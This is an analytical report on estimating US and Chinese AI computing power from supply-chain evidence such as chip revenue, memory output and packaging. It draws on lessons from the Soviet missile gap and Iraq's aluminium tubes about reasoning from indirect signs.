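# Using supply-chain evidence to check rival states' claims about advanced AI

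## What states claim about their AI, and why hardware might check it

The United States and China both make public claims about their artificial intelligence (AI) that the other country cannot inspect. On 21 April 2026, for example, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told a press conference that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflops is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, and the ministry calls computing power "intelligent" if it suits AI work. Zhang did not break the total down by chip or site.

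An outsider who wants to test that total cannot inspect Chinese data centres. But the computing power comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Making, selling, shipping, housing and powering these chips all leave observable signs, called supply-chain indicators. Analysts can use these indicators to estimate how many chips China has and compare the result with the ministry's number. The same method might help check other claims that rival states make about AI, though it suits some far better than others.

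### Four kinds of claim

Zhang's figure is a capacity claim, a statement about how much computing power for AI, or compute, a state or company has. The ministry updates it regularly. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that it had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier. Officials collect such data at least partly by asking companies for it. In *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice for a national survey, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization told telecom and cloud companies to report their capacity, their chip counts and the share of their chips that came from Chinese makers, and warned them against false entries. Because companies may misreport, a capacity claim can be wrong even if the minister who makes it is honest.

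A training claim is about the hardware or money used to train a particular model. Governments make these claims about each other's companies as well as their own. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which US export controls bar from China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The longer version in the Deccan Herald noted that the official declined to explain how the government knew, so the public could not judge the accusation.

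Capability claims are about what an AI system can do. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. When a company has released its model, people can check such claims by running it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments and is hardly neutral, but it committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) applied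 the same approach to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. These tests did not need hardware evidence, which becomes relevant to capability claims when outsiders have no access to the model, as with a military system or one that a company keeps for its own use.

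A restraint claim is a state's assertion that it is not doing something. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. According to an analysis from the think tank Brookings, this was not a formal agreement, and neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Chip counts would be useless for checking it, because keeping a human in the launch procedure requires no particular amount of hardware. They could be more useful for checking a promise not to train any model above an agreed size, because a very large training run occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. The subject has become topical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the advance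 of their models, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by warning against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### Why a state might misstate

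The most obvious reason to exaggerate is prestige. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that when Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, announced a total of 780 exaflops in August 2025, the announcement included China's world ranking. Official targets add domestic pressure. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, nearly four times the September 2026 figure, and the officials and companies that report progress will look better if the number is large. A large number may also attract investors, and it can serve as deterrence if it persuades Washington that export controls have failed or that China is too far along to hold back.

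States and companies also have reasons to understate their computing power. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had Blackwell chips installed in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited for the inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. A company that had received such chips would have good reason to say it trained its model on older or fewer ones. Governments may also want to avoid alarming a rival into a faster build-up or tighter controls. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's Mao Ning as saying in June 2026 that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", and boasts about computing power fit poorly with that message.

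These pressures can act on one country at the same time. China could plausibly overstate its national total while its companies understate how many banned American chips they run. American statements need similar care, because an official who favours tighter export controls gains from evidence that China is breaking the current ones. So an analyst has to judge the likely direction of bias for each claim rather than once for a whole government.

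### The traces an AI chip leaves

Hardware might help check states' claims about their AI because advanced chips are very hard to obtain without leaving a trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on advanced AI, makes this argument even for classified government programmes, which have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

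A chip begins with a designer, such as Nvidia, its American competitor AMD, or Google. Publicly traded designers publish their revenue, and analysts can divide the part that comes from AI chips by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, does this for AMD. The leading American designers have their chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields many dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors. TSMC's capacity and order book are evidence of production at this stage. Meanwhile, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and their sales also leave a record.

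Packaging brings the parts together. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the factory mounts dies and memory stacks on a common base. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks wafers, memory and packaging separately, because a count of finished chips does not show which of the three is limiting production. Packaging data can also support rough forecasts of output. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now put the figure at about 2 million.

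Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build the packaged chips into servers, and their sales records show who bought them. If the servers cross a border legally, the exporter files a customs declaration and the destination normally records an import. Smugglers avoid or falsify this paperwork, so evidence of the shipment may surface only in a criminal case. The data centre is large enough to see from space and draws a lot of electricity. An estimate by You and colleagues, based on satellite images and Amazon's statements, puts the total at two American sites at about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The training run, the last stage, leaves the least evidence. It uses power, and the developer may publish a technical report, but a satellite cannot distinguish one model's training from another's.

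Few firms control more than one or two of these stages, because each requires its own expertise and some require very expensive factories. Google designs the general architecture of its AI chip, the TPU. Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Amazon bought its own chip designer but still works with two outside design firms. This division of labour helps outside analysts a lot. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, but Broadcom tells its investors roughly how much it earns from such chips, and You and colleagues use that figure to estimate the number. Falsifying the whole record would require several companies, often in different countries, to keep false books that match.

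The argument for using supply-chain evidence weakens as a country brings more of the chain inside its own borders. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied on dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its Ascend processors, so foreign companies held part of the evidence. They hold less of it each time a Chinese supplier replaces a foreign one.

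### Measuring compute

AI developers use chips in two ways. Training builds a model from data, typically in a long run on many linked chips. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist mostly of arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point is a FLOP. It is easy to confuse a speed with an amount here. Exaflops measure how fast chips can calculate. The compute that goes into a model is a total number of FLOP:

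training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes to useful work. For example, chips with a combined rating of one exaflops that ran for 30 days at 40% utilisation would perform 10^18 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 operations, or about 10^24 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the same chips would need 60 days. A capacity figure gives only the combined rating, so estimating the total operations also requires the utilisation and the running time.

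Rated speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. China Electronics News' record of Zhang's press conference, *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026), gives the 1,882 exaflops as a 16-bit figure. The English report omits this, and a reader who assumed 8-bit ratings would estimate a fleet about half as large.

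Analysts often add up different chips using the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide each chip's top rated speed, usually for 8-bit arithmetic, by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C as a little under 0.8.

The H20 shows where this unit can mislead. Nvidia made the chip for China after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. It has about 0.15 of an H100's arithmetic speed but very high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Bandwidth often matters more for inference, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for every piece the processor must fetch large parts of the model from memory. The processor can therefore spend much of its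 time waiting for data. A ChinaTalk article describes the H20 as "arguably more powerful than the H100" for inference, though this is the writer's judgement and no benchmark is given.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If an H20 serves users as well as an H100, those chips have almost seven times the inference capacity that their H100e total suggests. H100e totals are therefore better for estimating how large a model China could train than how many people or AI agents it could serve.

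### From chips to capability

To get from the supply chain to what a state can do with AI, an analyst has to make a chain of inferences:

chips made → chips held → chips usable → compute spent on a model → capability

Outside estimates of Huawei's 910C output in 2025 range from about 300,000 to 653,000, so even the number of chips made is uncertain. Estimating how many chips are held also requires working out where they went, including the smuggled ones, and deciding how to treat chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. For this task, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines supply-chain monitoring with national intelligence work and physical inspections.

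Some of the chips a country holds are unusable because they are awaiting installation or have broken down. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips work well in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them, and that Chinese chips reach their rated speeds. In July 2026 China's industry ministry gave a rack utilisation rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). Rack utilisation is weak evidence of how hard the chips in the racks work. The ministry also counted 52 AI computing sites with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. The distribution of chips matters because a big training run is easier on one large cluster than on many scattered ones, although developers are getting better at spreading the work.

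Usable chips can train a new model, run an old one or do unrelated work. Sometimes the declared use is implausible, as in the example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. More often, busy chips could have several plausible uses. A real shortage of chips can rule out a very large training run, but having plenty shows only that the run was possible.

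The errors compound from one step to the next. Suppose the count of chips made, and each of the three steps from there to compute spent, could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 2.25. If they all ran in the same direction, it would be 1.5^4, or about 5. The worse case matters when a state is trying to deceive, because hiding factories, purchases and data centres lowers several of the estimates at once.

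The last step, from compute to capability, has no fixed conversion rate. Better methods get more capability from the same number of FLOP. A developer can also benefit from someone else's compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also accused it of distillation.

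## How to reason from indirect signs: theory and Cold War and Iraq cases

An analyst who cannot enter a rival's data centres has to judge its claims from indirect signs, such as a chipmaker's sales or a new power line. Intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades. They made two famous mistakes, over Soviet missiles around 1960 and Iraqi aluminium tubes in 2002, by drawing false conclusions from real observations.

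### When a sign counts as evidence

A sign supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A hidden AI data centre would need a large electricity substation, but so would a steelworks, so a new substation in a region full of steelworks is weak evidence of a data centre. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for the CIA, Heuer (1999) recommends listing the rival explanations and asking how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them.

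Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, does this with numbers. Zlotnick (1967), in *A Theorem for Prediction*, gave CIA analysts a simple version of it:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an analyst gives the claim before seeing the sign. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

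In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an industrial site hides an undeclared cluster, meaning a large group of linked AI chips that its owner has not reported. 80% of sites with a cluster have a big new substation, as do 20% of sites without one. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. If the analyst sees a substation, the odds become 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. If there is no substation, the ratio is 20/80 and the odds fall to 1 to 36, a chance of about 3%.

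Even after the analyst sees the substation, the site probably has no cluster, because sites without one are much more common. Of 1,000 such sites, 100 would have a cluster. Of those 100, 80 would have such a substation, and 180 of the other 900 would too.

The rule also means that if seeing a sign makes a claim more likely, not seeing it must make the claim less likely, so an analyst who counts both results as support for the same claim is making a mathematical error.

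In practice, analysts have to estimate figures like the 80% and the 20% themselves. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes how the CIA did this in 1969, when some officers feared a Soviet attack on China. Six analysts put the chance of an attack in September at anywhere from 20% to 85%. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them, including things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves. They then estimated how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not, and Fisk combined their answers using Bayes' rule.

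No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the calculated probability had stayed below their intuitive estimate. This is weak evidence for the method, because anything that lowered the estimates would have looked good in a month without an attack. Fisk did not claim that the method forecast better. Its clearer benefit was that it recorded why the analysts disagreed. One had treated a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

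### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the analyst in the invented example finds a second sign, also with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 9, and the chance of a cluster rises to 64%. Independent here means that once we know whether there is a cluster, seeing the first sign does not change the probability of the second.

Two reports from the same source fail this test. If the second report only repeats the first, it would have appeared whether or not the first was right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. An analyst who treated ten copies of one report as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would arrive at a probability above 99.99%.

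US intelligence made a mistake of this kind before the Iraq war. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel that President George W. Bush appointed to examine the intelligence on Iraq, describes an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball who invented a story about mobile biological weapons plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from him. Readers of the CIA's own reports generally could not tell whether several of them came from one person. The error also affected judgments about chemical weapons. Analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, but became more confident that it did because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

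Evidence about AI needs the same check for shared sources. Reuters and the Deccan Herald both carried the accusation that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned Blackwell chips, but they relied on the same unnamed official, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The overlap can be harder to see in estimates of chip production, for instance if two analysts start from the same guess about a factory's capacity.

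### Signs that are costly to fake or to hide

A government that lacks a capability can announce it as easily as one that has it, so the announcement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A huge data centre is stronger evidence, because few states would build and power one merely to support a boast.

The cost that matters is the cost to a state that lacks what it claims to have. In 2021 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, writing for the politics site Good Authority, noted speculation that China had wanted outsiders to find them, perhaps as part of a "shell game" to obscure how many missiles it had. An empty silo is cheaper than a silo with a missile in it, so the images were strong evidence of silos but weaker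 evidence of missiles. Similarly, a picture of a data centre is better evidence of the building than of the chips inside.

The best evidence depends on whether a state is more likely to overstate or understate its abilities. If it wants to look weaker than it is, an analyst needs signs that are hard to hide. Purchases from foreign companies are useful because the seller keeps its own records and may have no reason to protect the buyer.

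### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that two of the agency's papers that year accepted as fact that mass production had begun, although the agency had little evidence of its own.

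American analysts could observe the flight tests. These were slower than expected: a panel of experts had predicted 20 to 30 more by July 1959, and by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. But the tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, did continue, and from this the analysts inferred that Moscow would deploy it widely. An estimate that the agencies approved in February 1960 tied the low end of its forecast to the output of one missile factory and the high end to the output of two. Parkinson and Potter compare the forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

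| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force's estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Air Force dissented because it believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and that American intelligence was missing the evidence. According to a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 were 200 missiles from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents in the 1960 estimate served each service's short-term interests.

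There were reasons for doubt at the time. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range. This may have been partly because the U-2 spy plane had not yet photographed large parts of the country. But CIA analysts had also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and calculated that a force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort that large should have left signs almost everywhere, but the analysts could not find them.

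New evidence settled the matter over the following year. The United States obtained its first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and used better images to identify two ICBM complexes in the summer of 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. Tests of a smaller missile also suggested why Moscow might have decided to build few SS-6s, which were cumbersome and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. These sources were largely independent, so together they justified a much larger change of mind than any one alone.

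The resulting estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Soviet boasts of greater striking power thus had a real basis, but it lay in missiles that could not reach the United States.

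### Proving that something is absent

It is usually easier to prove that something exists than that it does not. One clear photograph can prove that a launch site exists, but failing to find a site is informative only if the search would probably have found it. In September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. Their range went as high as 25 launchers to allow for operational sites they might have missed. They had reason to be careful, because they had not previously suspected two of the five confirmed or possible complexes.

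A search of only part of a country can be good evidence against a large programme spread over many sites, though it is poor evidence against a single hidden site. Suppose a search covers half the country and finds every site in that half. It would miss a single randomly placed site half the time, but it would miss all of ten such sites only once in 1,024 cases. This calculation fails if the other side knows which half the satellites cover and puts all ten sites in the other half.

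Outsiders could more easily refute a claim that a country has very little compute than confirm that it has no secret AI cluster. How much searching is enough is partly a political question, and the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty disagreed about it too.

A change in how much analysts search can also mislead them. In 2002 American analysts thought Iraq was moving more chemical weapons because, from March, they saw more tanker trucks of a type it had once used to carry them. The WMD Commission found that the United States had greatly expanded its satellite photography of suspect sites that same month, so the increase in sightings may have come at least partly from taking more pictures. A rise in chip-smuggling prosecutions needs the same check, because it could reflect more smuggling or just more investigators.

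### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. It obtained samples from a shipment bound for Iraq, so nobody doubted that the purchase was real. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. In October 2002 a joint estimate presented the tubes as the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

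The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found that a programme to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained the purchase. It found no evidence of a centrifuge programme that would have used the tubes.

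All the American agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts gave this great weight. But the tubes could also work in a rocket, so this did little to show which use Iraq intended. More specific evidence favoured rockets. The WMD Commission notes that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made, and that Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy. The 2002 estimate treated the price of up to $17.50 per tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

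Even the size of the order led to opposite conclusions. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA took it to mean that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated that the tubes would be enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and pointed out that no country with a secret nuclear programme had ever run so many. Rockets, however, are used up in large numbers.

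Some of the errors were failures to check. The Army's intelligence centre for conventional weapons advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but its analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

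Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. An honest government and a lying one would both have said it, so the statement should have left the odds that the tubes were for centrifuges roughly unchanged. Instead, some analysts counted it in favour of centrifuges. They would hardly have treated a confession as evidence against centrifuges, so nothing Iraq said could have changed their minds.

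The dissenters did not get everything right. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion. According to extracts published by the Carnegie Endowment, it said that Iraq might have such a programme but that the available evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". The rocket explanation also did not fit all the evidence neatly. Shortly before the war, Iraq's rocket makers were accepting cruder local tubes while still trying to import precise ones, which the Survey Group attributed largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials.

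### How AI chips compare

AI chips are dual-use, as the tubes were, but their purpose is harder to determine. Measuring a tube and comparing it with a known rocket could largely settle what it was for. An H100 is the same chip whatever it is used for, so measuring it would not help. The WMD Commission also warned that an attempt to buy equipment is not the same as a working capability.

Another risk is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. American specialists considered the tubes too precise for rockets, but Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to appear to be fixing the rockets' poor accuracy. One's own experience seems a safer guide to physical matters than to motives. The CIA's estimate of the construction work behind a missile force pointed in the right direction, even though it came from American contractors. Likewise, a given chip should need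 about as much power in China as in the United States, but a Chinese local government might build a data centre for reasons an American company would not have.

Worst-case reading is harder to judge because it is sometimes appropriate. Analysts in 2002 knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They also remembered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission complained that analysts had leaned towards the worst case in the 2002 estimate without telling their readers. A government planning for a Chinese AI breakthrough may reasonably want to know the largest number of chips China could have, provided it does not mistake that number for the most likely one.

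States may exaggerate their capabilities or hide them. Khrushchev overstated his missile force. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991. Partly to appear strong, it kept obstructing inspectors even after it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. The missile gap does not show that a rival's boasts are always empty, nor do Iraq's aluminium tubes show that suspicious purchases are always innocent.

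Analysts of AI chips have one large advantage over those who studied Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union built its missiles almost entirely in secret, whereas many AI chips pass through companies that publish accounts and answer to investors. But disputes about chips may be harder to settle, because satellites could photograph missile launchers but cannot count the processors inside a building, and chips are much easier to move.

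Estimates can roughly agree and still all be wrong if they share a false assumption. In 1960, American forecasts of the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200, a factor of four. The true number was 4. All the forecasters had assumed that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 in quantity. The published estimates for Huawei's 910C output in 2025 differ by a factor of little more than two. They deserve more trust to the extent that they start from separate evidence, such as sales records and factory capacity, and do not share an assumption that could be wrong.

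## Counting chips from company accounts and factory output

Nvidia does not publish how many AI chips it sells in China, but it reports its revenue every three months. Falsifying those accounts would expose the company to prosecution and to lawsuits from its own shareholders, so the revenue figures are better evidence than most official announcements. To turn them into chips, an outsider divides:

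chips sold = revenue from one chip model ÷ average price of that model

Nvidia rarely publishes either number for a single model, so analysts have to estimate both.

### From revenue to chips

You and colleagues begin with the revenue of Nvidia's data centre division. In recent years 80–85% of it has come from computing products and the rest from networking equipment, such as the switches and cables that link chips. They subtract a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divide the remaining computing revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. They take prices from journalists and market analysts.

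The H20 is a simple case. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the spring of 2025. You et al. put the price that year at $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, which implies about 350,000 to 460,000 chips. For 2024, they cite an analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s, sold for more than $12 billion. The total for the two periods is roughly 1.4 million chips.

The price is often the less certain input. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because big customers get discounts and partly because some reports divide the price of a whole server by the number of chips in it. You et al. handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a price and a revenue share from the plausible ranges and calculates the number of chips each time. For sales of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, in early 2022, the median was about 148,000 chips, with a 90% range of 113,000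 to 191,000.

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each chip separately.) The model of You and colleagues estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low.

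The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks. When You and colleagues fixed a bug in their code, their count rose above Nvidia's number, so they raised their assumed prices to bring the count back down. The Blackwell result is a fairer test, and its 15% error is small compared with most others in this field.

Dividing revenue by price gives a poor estimate of output if the analyst misses a change in price. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, shipped only 11% more memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but at prices about 57% higher. An analyst who assumed steady prices would have concluded that output had risen by about three-quarters.

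### Legal sales to China

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many foreign AI chips Chinese customers have bought legally:

| Chip | Legal to sell until | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
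| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the rated computing power. H800s make up 6% of the chips but a quarter of the power, because Nvidia reduced the speed of data transfer between them without reducing their arithmetic speed.

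Most of the uncertainty comes from the oldest chip, the A100. Nvidia sold it worldwide, so an analyst has to guess what share went to China. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market because American export controls had banned it from selling its more powerful chips there. Almost every sale of these models was to China, so the controls made China's legal purchases easier to count. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock outside China in mid-2025, in a quarter when it sold none to China.

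The AMD figures are less reliable. AMD does not usually separate its AI chips from its ordinary server processors, and You and colleagues said it was unclear whether the MI308X ever shipped in large numbers. But even if AMD sold none, the total would fall by only about 5%.

Legal imports seem to have added little since ChinaTalk made its count. Washington now allows some sales of the H200, which has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each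 company's American licence was for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Together, the two licences could therefore have brought fewer than 100,000 H100e to the mainland.

The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without explaining why. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

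All this leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Nvidia's accounts do not identify.

### Memory as the limit on Chinese output

Huawei is not publicly traded and does not publish sales of its Ascend chips. Estimates differ over what to count. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025, while *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. A low number also made the department's export controls look effective.

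The difference in definition matters because Huawei built many of its chips from foreign parts. Engineers can identify these parts by opening a finished chip and examining what is inside, which is called a teardown. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. This shows that the 910C was not a purely Chinese product, but a teardown of one chip cannot show what fraction of the others have the same parts.

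Evidence from suppliers suggests that the foreign parts were not rare. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, which would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. They also estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, including 7 million in December 2024, after Washington announced a ban but before it took effect. Huawei's output in 2025 was therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could keep producing once the stockpiles ran out.

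To estimate that, analysts look for the scarcest part. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910B. They concluded that HBM was the limit, because there was not enough of it to finish all these chips. When memory is the limit, the calculation is:

chips = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

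Huawei's 910C uses eight memory stacks. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which is enough for 250,000 chips if every assembled chip works. Their range was 250,000 to 300,000 chips, though the upper end would take 2.4 million stacks. A more optimistic assumption of 7 million stacks gives about 610,000 chips, even if the packaging yield (the share of assembled chips that work) is only 70%. The estimate therefore more than doubles depending on CXMT's stack output, which the company does not publish.

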